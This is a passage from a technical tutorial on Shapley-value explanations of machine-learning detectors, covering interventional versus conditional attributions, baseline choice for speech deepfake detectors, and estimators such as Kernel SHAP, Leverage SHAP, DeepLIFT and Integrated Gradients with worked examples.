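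The null player axiom does not prevent a feature that the model ignores from receiving a share, such as the 0.25 given to *x*₂. The axiom requires a zero share only for a player that never changes the value of a coalition, and in the conditional game *x*₂ does change one. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional method still gave non-zero shares to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such a share that a model responds to a feature it was required to ignore.

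### The case for respecting dependence

The argument against the interventional method is that it combines parts of different examples into inputs that may resemble nothing the model has ever processed. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a handwritten digit whose missing pixels come from other digits, leaving a scatter of strokes. The data manifold is the small region of possible inputs where real data lie. Training does little to control a network's output outside that region, so an average over such inputs may reflect erratic behaviour that never affects a real decision.

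In one example, a network was trained to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. The interventional share of sex fell to zero in the second version, while the conditional shares were similar in both. The zero correctly reflects that the second network no longer responds to the field for sex. But the network can reach much the same predictions through other fields that are correlated with sex, so an auditor would be wrong to take the zero as evidence of equal treatment.

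In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a related reason for crediting unused features. Their linear model of mortality did not include body mass index, but the index still received a conditional share because it correlates with features the model used. Such a share could reveal that a model relies on substitutes for a feature its developers deliberately left out, though they note that a simple analysis of correlations can also do this.

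*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) developed ways to estimate the conditional expectation. One assumes that the features follow a normal distribution. Another gives more weight to training examples that resemble the input on the features present. In a simulation with ten dependent features, the standard interventional method had an average error of 1.182 per share, and a combination of these two methods reduced it to 0.199.

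That result cannot settle the dispute, because Aas and colleagues measured error against the exact conditional shares, which are what their own method estimates. Janzing and colleagues got the opposite result in experiments with the same weakness. They used linear models and took a feature's weight times its distance from its average as the correct share, which for a linear model is the interventional Shapley value they defend.

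### Tests with an outside standard

Frye and colleagues also ran a test in which the right answer does not depend on either definition. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. The remaining 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to flag the outliers without error. In a good explanation of an outlier, those five features should have the five largest shares.

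The interventional shares failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional shares failed far less often. Splicing caused the interventional failures. If the hidden value is 0 in one normal point and 1 in another, combining them produces a point whose features disagree, which is what the detector flags. The interventional shares described how the detector responds to such mixtures, but they explained poorly why it had flagged a real outlier.

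Detectors of fake speech may have the same problem. A coalition that is half one genuine recording and half another can change speaker and room mid-word, so a detector could reasonably score it as spoofed although every piece is genuine.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they tested one case for each choice. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then reset each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, starting with the feature with the largest share. The predicted risk fell much further when the interventional shares determined the order. This result is close to guaranteed, because those shares describe the effect of resetting one feature while leaving the others alone. It still matters to an applicant who wants to know which features drove the bank model's prediction.

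In the second case, they simulated patients' response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes' activity plus noise, included those genes among 1,000, and trained a model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group. The conditional shares recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. A researcher choosing genes for laboratory tests wants to find those that affect the response, whether or not the model kept them. Interventional shares worked about as well with a model that spreads weight over correlated genes, and this approach took seconds, compared with six hours of preparation for the conditional calculation.

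Both groups' results suggest that conditional shares mainly describe the data. Frye and colleagues confirmed this by predicting whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 coalitions, and the resulting shares agreed with the conditional shares of a single model trained on all ten features. Conditional shares can therefore replace retraining and require less computation, but like retraining, they are limited as an explanation of one particular detector.

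### Inputs that never occur

The matching features make it possible to test both sides on impossible inputs. On every input that occurs, the following three models return the same score:

| Model | Interventional shares of *x*₁, *x*₂ | Conditional shares of *x*₁, *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| *x*₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 11*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The third model outputs 11 for the input (1, 0) and −10 for (0, 1). Neither input occurs in the data, where the output is always 0 or 1, but these two scores produce interventional shares of 5.5 and −5. Someone who reads the shares as the reasons for an ordinary decision would think that two large, opposing effects had nearly cancelled out.

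The conditional shares have the opposite defect, since they hide the third model's instability completely. This matters if (1, 0) can occur, and a detector's developers can't rule that out. Adversaries try to fool detectors, and a new speech generator may break a regularity that held in all the training data. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ were two acoustic properties that always occur together in known recordings, a forger who separated them would find the third model easy to manipulate, a weakness that interventional shares would have shown its developers.

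The conditional calculation can also fail on such an input, because if no known recording combines the properties in a coalition, there is nothing to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a milder form of this problem that affects ordinary data. When each measurement is precise enough to be unique, fixing any one feature leaves only the input being explained. Whichever feature joins first then receives the whole difference from the average score, so over all the orders every feature gets the same share. In their diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise was enough to cause this. Averaging over similar values instead of identical ones helped, but the shares depended on how similar the values had to be.

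An analyst would need a generative model to fill in the missing parts of a sound or image plausibly. This is awkward when the detector is meant to recognise generated material. Synthetic speech in the gaps may contain the artefacts that the detector responds to, so the filling itself could raise the coalition's score.

### Later positions

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option: set the present features by intervention, but let the change affect other features as it would in the world. This requires knowing which features cause which. If *x*₁ causes *x*₂ in the matching example, setting *x*₂ does not change *x*₁, and the shares are 0.5 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. If *x*₂ causes *x*₁, setting *x*₂ to 1 also sets *x*₁ to 1, and the shares are 0.25 each.

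Researchers have not agreed on one version since then. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses only conditional shares, on the grounds that the alternatives overemphasise a model's algebraic form at the expense of the statistics of the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which estimates the missing features' effect with networks pretrained on many tables of data, describes the conditional version as standard. But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use the interventional version by default. It also says that existing packages for conditional importance across a dataset provide no confidence intervals with proven coverage, so their users can't tell how much of a difference in importance is sampling error.

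Papers also use the terms inconsistently. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for the version that follows the causal relationships among the features, and "random baseline" for what most papers call interventional. Sarpong and Commey say every paper should state which value function it computes.

The evidence favours interventional or baseline shares for finding out what a detector responds to, because conditional shares can credit a cue that the detector ignores. Conditional shares are suited to finding out which cues in a dataset are informative about fakes. Anyone using interventional shares should also check whether the mixed inputs receive scores far outside the range for real recordings, since such scores could dominate the averages.

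### Silence, typical recordings and genuine recordings

The choice of baseline or background set can matter as much as the choice of expectation. Suppose a detector gives higher scores to speech that resembles spoofed speech. In this invented example, a disputed recording scores 5, genuine recordings average −3, spoofed recordings average 3, and digital silence scores 4.

| What replaces the absent parts | Score with nothing present | Total to divide |
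|---|---|---|
| Digital silence | 4 | 1 |
| Genuine and spoofed recordings in equal numbers | 0 | 5 |
| Genuine recordings only | −3 | 8 |

With silence as the baseline, the shares explain why this recording scores 1 point more than a blank one, a comparison few people need. With a mixed background set, they explain why it scores higher than a typical recording, but what counts as typical depends on the mixture. If nine tenths of the background recordings are spoofed, the starting score rises to 2.4 and only 2.6 points remain to be divided. With genuine recordings as the background, the shares describe what separates the disputed recording from genuine speech, which is usually the comparison a forensic examiner needs.

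Using silence as the baseline can also hide a detector's reliance on silence, the best known shortcut in the field. Replacing a pause made of exact zeros with silence changes nothing, so the pause gets no credit even if the detector depends on it. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* found this effect in an image classifier. With an all-black baseline, dark pixels received little credit even where they formed an important part of the picture. They received much more when the background was 1,000 random training images.

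No replacement sound is neutral. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) tested three sound classifiers on clips that had been entirely replaced by a filling. Two of them labelled a clip of zeros as silence, and the third labelled it as music. When the filling was random noise, one classifier labelled 969 of 1,100 clips as white noise. A coalition's score can therefore include evidence that the filling added.

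Averaging the waveforms of many recordings does not give a usable "average recording", because positive and negative values largely cancel and the result is close to silence. Images have a similar problem. Sarpong and Commey note that the average of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey. An analyst who wants an average should average the scores over a background set, as the interventional expectation does.

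The background set can also be narrower. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* explains the predicted mortality risk of a 74-year-old man. When the background was the general population, his age and sex had large shares. When it contained only older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. An examiner could likewise compare a disputed phone call with genuine calls in the same language and over the same type of connection. The shares would then largely exclude differences due to language or connection, and the remaining differences would be more likely to concern forgery. But if a phone line wrongly raises the detector's forgery score, this comparison would hide the error, so a developer looking for such faults should use a broader background.

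Parts of a text can actually be deleted. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) explains the outputs of language models by removing parts of the prompt, and takes the output for an empty prompt as the starting value. Deletion is still not neutral, because an email with half its words missing is ungrammatical, and a phishing detector may react to the broken grammar.

### Choosing the pieces

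An analyst must also decide how large a piece counts as one feature. The speech detector's four-second input could be divided into 64,600 samples, 200 frames of 20 milliseconds or about ten words. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) uses words, which listeners can check. Analysts usually divide images into square patches or "superpixels" (groups of neighbouring pixels).

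The size of the pieces affects the scores as well as the readability. *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection* (2022) masked parts of ten-second clips and found that many short gaps reduced accuracy more than fewer, longer gaps with the same total length. A coalition of short frames has many such gaps, so part of any change in its score may come from cutting up the audio. The paper also notes that cutting a waveform abruptly to zero creates spurious patterns in the spectrogram at the edges of the gap, so dividing a clip into more pieces produces more of these patterns.

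Grouping features before the calculation can give a different result from adding up their shares afterwards. For the three cues that produce a score of 6 only when all are present, adding the shares of two cues gives 4, but treating those two as one feature gives 3. Aas and colleagues calculate the shares first, then add them up within clusters of correlated features. In a model of mortgage defaults, they reduced 28 features to 12 clusters. The totals still depended on the definition of absence. For one customer, the cluster that lowered the predicted risk most under the standard interventional method raised it most under their conditional estimate.

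Grouping features before the calculation can remove the conflict between the two expectations. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ form one feature, its share is 0.5 under both expectations for all three models in the earlier table, because the calculation never separates the two values and so never creates an impossible input. Chen and colleagues point out that the interventional and conditional shares agree when the features are independent. An analyst can get closer to independence by grouping strongly dependent parts of the input into one feature.

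Grouping speech into larger pieces, such as words, removes only some of the dependence between features, because all the words in a recording share a speaker, a microphone and a room. It also locates the evidence less precisely. With words as the features, an examiner can report which word raised the score most, but not whether the cue was in its vowel or in the silence just before it.

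## How the scores are computed for a neural network

The number of pieces also determines how much computing an explanation takes, since *M* features form 2^*M* coalitions. A detector that handles 100 recordings per second can score all the coalitions of ten words in about ten seconds, but it would need four months for thirty features and about 350 years for forty. Two hundred 20-millisecond frames form about 10^60 coalitions, and the number of coalitions for 64,600 separate samples has more than 19,000 digits. Averaging over a background set multiplies the work by the size of the set.

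Some estimators run the detector on a sample of coalitions and need only its outputs. Others use the network's weights, which is much faster, but most of them compute something slightly different from the Shapley value.

### Why there is no general shortcut

An analyst who can run a model but not inspect it needs the score of every coalition to compute the exact shares. Each coalition's score has a non-zero weight in every feature's share, so one unknown score leaves all the shares undetermined.

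Inspecting the model does not, in general, make the shares easy to estimate. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) discusses why estimating them to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of search problems, including many with no known fast method. To see why estimation is hard, suppose a model outputs 1 when feature A is present and the other features satisfy some logical formula, and 0 otherwise. A's share is zero if no combination of the other features satisfies the formula, and positive otherwise. An estimate within 10% of the share would be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so it would show whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

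Keeping the error below a fixed size, such as 0.1 on the logit scale, is much easier, and random sampling can do it. Some kinds of model, including linear models and decision trees, also have fast exact methods. Lundberg and Lee give one for the maximum of *M* numbers that takes about *M*² steps. Neural networks contain many such simple parts, and some of the faster methods make use of this.

### Sampling the joining orders

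Permutation sampling replaces the average over all joining orders with an average over a random sample of them:

1. Draw a random order of the features and start from the baseline.
2. Switch the features to their actual values one at a time, running the detector after each switch.
3. Credit each feature with the change in score at its own switch.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

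For 200 frames, each order takes 199 new runs of the network, because the starting and ending scores are the same for every order. The credits in each order add up to the full difference between those two scores, so the total is correct after a single order. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual shares are accurate.

The typical error of such averages shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*). In the earlier example of three cues with shares of 2, 2 and 1, cue B contributes 1 in half of the orders and 3 in the other half. Its estimated share has a typical error of 0.1 after 100 orders and 0.01 after 10,000. Cue A contributes 2 in every order, so a single order gives its exact share.

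Running each order in reverse as well removes the error in this example. B contributes 1 in the order A, B, C and 3 in the order C, B, A, and these average to 2, the correct value. This works for every order because the cues interact only in pairs. If three cues had an effect only when all three were present, some error would remain.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, Kernel SHAP, treats the problem as a regression. It looks for the additive explanation model *g* that comes closest to the detector's scores over all coalitions, with a weight on each squared error:

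*π*(*S*) = (*M* − 1) / [*C*(*M*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*M* − |*S*|)]

Here *C*(*M*, |*S*|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as *S*. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces *g* to match their scores exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that the best-fitting shares under these weights are the Shapley values. Abraham Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

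We can check this with the three cues. With *M* = 3, the weight is 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3 for a single cue and 2/(3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3 for a pair, so all six errors have equal weight. Let the shares be *a*, *b* and *c*, which must add up to 5.

| Cues present | Score | Prediction of *g* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | *a* | 2 − *a* |
| B | 1 | *b* | 1 − *b* |
| C | 0 | *c* | −*c* |
| A, B | 3 | 5 − *c* | *c* − 2 |
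| A, C | 2 | 5 − *b* | *b* − 3 |
| B, C | 3 | 5 − *a* | *a* − 2 |

The sum of the squared errors is 2(*a* − 2)² + (*b* − 1)² + (*b* − 3)² + *c*² + (*c* − 2)². It is smallest when *a* is 2, *b* is midway between 1 and 3, and *c* is midway between 0 and 2. The regression therefore returns 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5 as required.

With more features, the weights become very uneven. Among 15 features, a coalition of one has a weight of 1/15, about 1,700 times the weight of a coalition of seven. Fitting *g* to all the coalitions would still require every score, so Kernel SHAP samples coalitions, favouring the sizes with large weights, and fits *g* to the sample.

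Every run of the detector then helps to estimate every share, whereas a run in permutation sampling helps to estimate at most two. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that if the detector just adds up its features, the estimate is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to solve the equations. Interactions between features cause the remaining error.

Lundberg and Lee reported that Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs than earlier sampling methods to reach the same accuracy. Later test results mostly support this. Witter and colleagues compared the SHAP software's versions of these methods on eight datasets, with 40 runs per feature. Kernel SHAP's average error was about 40% lower than that of permutation sampling, but on a breast cancer dataset it was more than twice as high.

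### Opposite coalitions

Paired sampling is the most effective improvement to Kernel SHAP and one of the simplest. Whenever the program scores a coalition, it also scores the coalition of all the features left out of the first. In Musco and Witter's tests, this alone cut the squared error of their estimator by a factor of about four or more.

Researchers used paired sampling for years without a general explanation of why it worked. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proved that Kernel SHAP with paired sampling returns exactly the same shares as a larger regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. With 200 frames, the analyst gets the benefit of modelling all 19,900 pairs without fitting a term for each.

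Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give the underlying reason. A Shapley value depends only on the differences between the scores of opposite coalitions, *v*(*S*) − *v*(*S*ᶜ), where *S*ᶜ contains the features missing from *S*. For cue B, the differences are:

- 5 − 0 = 5 for all three cues against none
- 1 − 2 = −1 for B against A and C
- 3 − 0 = 3 for A and B against C
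- 3 − 2 = 1 for B and C against A

The formula gives B's first two contributions a weight of 1/3 each and the others 1/6 each, so B's share is 5/3 − 1/3 + 3/6 + 1/6 = 2. Raising the scores of two opposite coalitions by the same amount doesn't change the shares. Paired sampling cancels such an increase, while unpaired sampling leaves it in as noise.

### Estimators with guarantees, and their successors

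Musco and Witter replaced Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities, which were a reasonable guess, with ones based on leverage scores, which measure how much each equation matters to the solution of a regression. Computing leverage scores for 2^*M* equations would normally be infeasible, but they proved that the score for a coalition *S* is 1/*C*(*M*, |*S*|). Their program, Leverage SHAP, can therefore pick a coalition size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size.

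They also proved that, with high probability, on the order of *M* log *M* + *M*/*ε* runs keep the squared error of the shares below *εγ* times the shares' squared size. The factor *γ* measures how much the best additive model misses relative to what it captures. It is 3 for the three-cue detector and 0 for one that always adds 2, 2 and 1 for the same cues. The guarantee is therefore weakest for detectors that depend heavily on combinations of cues. Musco and Witter report that other researchers have since proved guarantees for Kernel SHAP too.

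On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the error of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the SHAP software. On the hardest dataset, with ten runs per feature, the squared error was 1.4% of the squared size of the shares for Leverage SHAP, 2.3% for the optimised Kernel SHAP and 11.8% for the basic version. Without squaring, Leverage SHAP's error was about 12% of the overall size of the shares, so small shares can easily have the wrong sign or rank.

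Later estimators fit a more flexible model to the sampled scores. Regression MSR (Witter and colleagues) fits a model whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute, such as a set of decision trees, then uses the sample to estimate each feature's share of the error left by the fit. This correction makes the estimate converge to the exact values as the sample grows, even if the fit is poor. With 40 runs per feature, the tree version had about 29% of Leverage SHAP's error. This comparison may favor the tree version, because for datasets with 30 or more features the models being explained were also made of trees.

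OddSHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, uses trees only to find the important interactions, then runs a regression on those that can affect the shares. They tested it on tree models and on two neural networks, for which they could compute exact shares by scoring every coalition. The table gives average squared errors with roughly 100 runs per feature, and the units differ between columns.

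| Estimator | Text network, 14 words or word parts | Image network, 16 patches | Tree model of crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.75 |
| Regression MSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP was clearly the best of these on the crime data, but Regression MSR was slightly better on both neural networks. Another tested method, which assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero, was among the most accurate on several tree models but worse than permutation sampling on both networks. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that these interactions are largely negligible in the tree models but not in deep networks. Rankings from tree models are therefore weak evidence of which estimator suits a speech detector.

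None of these methods uses the scores already observed to choose the next coalition. *ShaplEIG* (2026) introduced an adaptive method, which keeps a statistical model of the scores and always picks the coalition expected to reduce uncertainty about the shares the most. Updating that model after every run can take hours or days. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel and colleagues, 2026) cut this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634, partly by modelling only the differences between opposite coalitions. On average, it beats the non-adaptive methods for the same total computing time when each score takes at least a tenth of a second to compute and a few thousand scores are enough. A single run of a speech detector may be faster than that, but averaging each coalition's score over 100 background recordings could take a second, which would favour the adaptive method.

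If a recording is divided into 200 frames and each frame is a feature, ten coalitions per feature makes 2,000 coalitions. Running the network on each coalition with 100 background recordings takes 200,000 runs, or about 33 minutes at 100 runs per second. That is practical for an examiner with one disputed recording, but not for a developer who wants to explain 50,000 recordings.

### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

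Much faster methods pass shares backwards through the network, from the output to the input. DeepLIFT runs the network once on the input and once on a baseline, and records the difference in each unit's activation. It then assigns each connection a multiplier, which is the connection's contribution to the receiving unit's change divided by the sending unit's change.

In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a non-linear function with one input, the rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input. Multiplying the multipliers along each path from an input feature to the network's output, then adding the products, gives the multiplier for that feature. The feature's share is this multiplier times the change in the feature.

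A network with a single unit is enough to compare this with the Shapley value:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In this example, the network computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), the input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Going from the baseline to the input, the sum inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 2, a change of 3, while the output rises from 0 to 2. The multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in the sum, or 2/3, so *x*₁ gets 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 and *x*₂ gets 1 × 2/3 = 2/3.

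The exact Shapley values are computed from the four coalition scores, *f*(0, 0) = 0, *f*(2, 0) = 1, *f*(0, 1) = 0 and *f*(2, 1) = 2. If *x*₁ joins first, each feature contributes 1. If *x*₂ joins first, *x*₂ contributes 0 and *x*₁ contributes 2. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.5 for *x*₁ and 0.5 for *x*₂.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* explains the difference. The rescale rule treats all the inputs to a unit as one group and divides the group's effect in proportion to each input's contribution to the weighted sum. Here the contributions are 2 and 1, so the output of 2 splits into 4/3 and 2/3. This split does not account for the fact that *x*₂ alone cannot raise the sum above zero. RevealCancel, a later DeepLIFT rule, puts positive and negative contributions in separate groups and calculates exact Shapley values for the two groups. Both contributions are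 positive here, so RevealCancel gives the same scores as the rescale rule.

Deep SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's adaptation of DeepLIFT. It computes the multipliers for each small component of the network from exact Shapley values. One such component is a unit that outputs the maximum of its inputs. For inputs of 5, 4 and 0 with baselines of zero, the shares of the maximum are 3, 2 and 0. The two larger inputs split the first 4 points equally because either could have supplied them, and the largest gets the last point because no other input could have supplied it. A ReLU has a single input, so its exact multiplier is the same as under the rescale rule, and Deep SHAP therefore also returns 4/3 and 2/3. Combining exact shares for every component does not generally give exact shares for the whole network.

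The original version used the average of the background inputs as its single baseline. The interventional expectation requires computing the shares against each background input and then averaging them, which can give a different result for non-linear models. Suppose a model is ReLU(*x* − 1), the input is 3 and the background inputs are 0 and 4. The model outputs 2 for the input, and 0 and 3 for the background inputs, so the correct share is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The average background input is 2, for which the model outputs 1, so the original version would give a share of 2 − 1 = 1.

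DeepLIFT can also give different shares for two detectors that behave identically, if their networks are built differently. The expressions ReLU(*x*₁ − 1 − *x*₂) and ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − *x*₂) have the same value whenever *x*₂ is not negative. For the input (4, 1) and a baseline of zeros, both outputs are 2, and the exact shares are 2.5 for *x*₁ and −0.5 for *x*₂. The rescale rule gives 2.67 and −0.67 for the first expression and 3 and −1 for the second.

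### Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP

Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, avoids this dependence on construction. It moves in a straight line from the baseline *b* to the input *x* and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

IG*ᵢ* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)) d*t*

The derivative measures how fast the score changes when only feature *i* changes. In the ReLU example, the line runs through the points (2*t*, *t*), where the sum inside the ReLU is 3*t* − 1. This sum is negative for the first third of the line, where both derivatives are 0, and positive for the rest, where both are 1. The average derivative is 2/3, and the shares are again 4/3 and 2/3. This method always matches the rescale rule for one non-linear function of a weighted sum, but may not match it for deeper networks.

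The method corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with infinitely many tiny players. If each feature is cut into thousands of equal slices and the slices are added in random order, nearly the same fraction of every feature is present at any moment, so the path from baseline to input is nearly straight. The ordinary Shapley value instead switches each feature on in one step. In the example, it averages the route through (2, 0) with the route through (0, 1) and uses none of the points in between.

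A program approximates the integral by averaging the derivatives at several points on the line. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all features, so the number of passes needn't grow with the number of features. The shares should add up to the difference in score. If they don't, the program used too few points. In the example, using only two points, *t* = 1/4 and *t* = 3/4, gives shares of 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5 instead of the correct total of 2.

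The line consists of the same recording at steadily rising volume if the baseline is digital silence, or a gradual mixture of two recordings if the baseline is another recording. This avoids the abrupt splices that coalitions create, but a detector may respond just as oddly to two overlapping voices. If a detector first adjusts every recording to a standard loudness, its score is the same at every volume above zero. With digital silence as the baseline, the sampled derivatives then produce shares that add up to zero, even if the recording and digital silence have very different scores.

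GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, estimates the average of Integrated Gradients over a background set. For each draw, it picks a random background input and a random point on the line from that input to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's derivative at that point by the feature's change from the background input to the actual input, and averages the results over many draws. In the ReLU example, a draw gives shares of (0, 0) with probability 1/3 and (2, 1) with probability 2/3. Neither pair adds up to the correct total of 2, and after 100 draws the share of *x*₁ still has a typical error of about 0.09.

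### One total, different shares

| Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP with all coalitions | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT (rescale rule) and Deep SHAP | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| GradientSHAP, average of many draws | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

The SHAP software includes Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP and a version of GradientSHAP, and papers often call the results of all three "SHAP values". Even unlimited sampling would not make them agree, because Kernel SHAP approaches the Shapley value and GradientSHAP approaches the Aumann–Shapley value.

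The choice of estimator can change which feature gets the largest share. If the network's output is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + 0.8*x*₂, every method gives *x*₂ 0.8 from the second term. The exact total shares are 1.5 for *x*₁ and 1.3 for *x*₂. Deep SHAP and Integrated Gradients give 1.33 and 1.47, so a report based on either would list *x*₂ as the main cause of the score. Both pairs of shares add up to 2.8. Readers therefore need to know the estimator, the baseline and the number of runs used to produce the shares.

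### Chains of models

Some detectors combine different kinds of model. For example, a neural network may turn a recording into a few hundred numbers, which a set of decision trees then classifies. DeepLIFT cannot pass shares through the trees, and exact methods for trees cannot explain the network. The generalised rescale rule in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* connects them:

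1. Divide the final score among the inputs to the last model, using any method whose shares add up correctly for that kind of model.
2. For each of these inputs, divide its share by the amount it changed between the baseline and the actual recording. If it did not change, use zero.
3. Explain the input's change in terms of the previous model's inputs, and multiply those shares by the ratio from step 2.
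4. Add up the results for each of the previous model's inputs, and continue back to the original features.

Suppose the trees give one of the network's outputs a share of 3, and this output rose by 1.5 from its baseline value. Each unit of the rise then gets a share of 2. If the opening silence accounts for 1.0 of the rise and the speech for 0.5, the silence gets 2 and the speech gets 1. The shares add up to the same total at every stage. The procedure also produces shares for the numbers passed between the models.

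When the chain includes neural networks, the rule still only approximates the Shapley values, but it is fast. In one test, where a network extracted features from images of handwritten digits and a tree model identified the zeros, it was about ten times faster than methods that treat the chain as a black box. The rule also lets organisations explain a joint decision without sharing their models. For example, a bank can send a credit agency the share of the decision attributed to the agency's credit score, and the agency can divide that share among its own data. All parties must use the same baseline inputs.

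Chen, Lundberg and Lee, who developed the rule, recommend it for debugging and for finding leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to run a method with the full Shapley guarantees to completion, or to use a model that people can interpret directly. A forensic report on one recording is high-stakes work, and there is usually time for the half-hour of computing it might need.

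### Networks that predict the shares

A developer with many recordings to explain can train a second network to output the shares directly. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains this network on random inputs and coalitions to reduce the weighted error that Kernel SHAP minimises, so it doesn't need the exact shares as training examples. After training, the network can explain a new input in one pass.

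Training FastSHAP takes a lot of computation up front. If it takes 10 million runs of the detector, and Kernel SHAP would take 2,000 per recording, FastSHAP saves computation only after 5,000 recordings. Its predictions can also be wrong for recordings unlike those in the training data, such as fakes from a new generator, which are often the ones a developer most wants to understand. Checking that the scores have the correct total does not reveal these errors, because FastSHAP can adjust its output to match that total, but comparing some of its explanations with those of a slower estimator can.

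### Models with random outputs

All these methods assume that the same input always gets the same score. Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so a model asked whether an email is phishing may answer differently each time. Naudot and colleagues worked out that this can stop the Shapley values from adding up to the total. In the sum of all the shares, the score of every partial coalition is added in some places and subtracted in others, and these terms normally cancel. If the program queries the model again each time a coalition appears, its scores can differ and the terms may not cancel.

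Storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it restores the correct total and, for ten features, reduces the number of queries from 10,240 in the direct calculation to 1,024. But the shares then depend on which answers came first, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition makes the shares more stable, though they still don't add up exactly if the program draws new answers at each step. An analyst can do both by storing an average for each coalition.

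Naudot and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1 mini with prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Each coalition's score was the similarity between the answer it produced and the answer to the full prompt. The stored version stayed closest to the direct calculation, while leave-one-out varied much more with the number of symptoms. The test was small, and the direct calculation used as the standard was itself random.

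For detection, an analyst can often avoid the problem by using the logit for "phishing" minus the logit for "legitimate" as the score. A language model computes these logits before it picks a word, so the score involves no random choice of words and the ordinary estimators apply.

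## How to test whether an attribution is faithful

Even accurate Shapley values can mislead the person who reads them. Suppose a report gives the opening silence of a recording a share of +2. A reader might conclude any of the following:

- The arithmetic is right, so +2 is the silence's Shapley value for the chosen features, value function and background set.
- The detector depends on the silence.
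- Shortening the silence would lower the score and could change the decision.

Computing the shares correctly doesn't guarantee either of the other two claims. For example, correctly computed conditional shares can credit a feature that the detector ignores. The sign of a share can also suggest the wrong direction of change, even for a detector with only one feature.

### One feature, four detectors

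With one feature there is only one joining order, so the share is the score minus the average score over the background set:

*φ* = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)]

This formula does not include the slope of *f* at *x*, which determines how the score responds to a small change. The table gives the scores of four invented detectors that measure only the length of the opening silence. The recording to explain has 0.5 seconds of silence. The background set contains two recordings, one with no silence and one with 1.0 seconds.

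| Behaviour near 0.5 s | 0 s | 0.4 s | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 1.0 s | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +2 |
| Falling | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | +2 |
| Flat | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | +2 |
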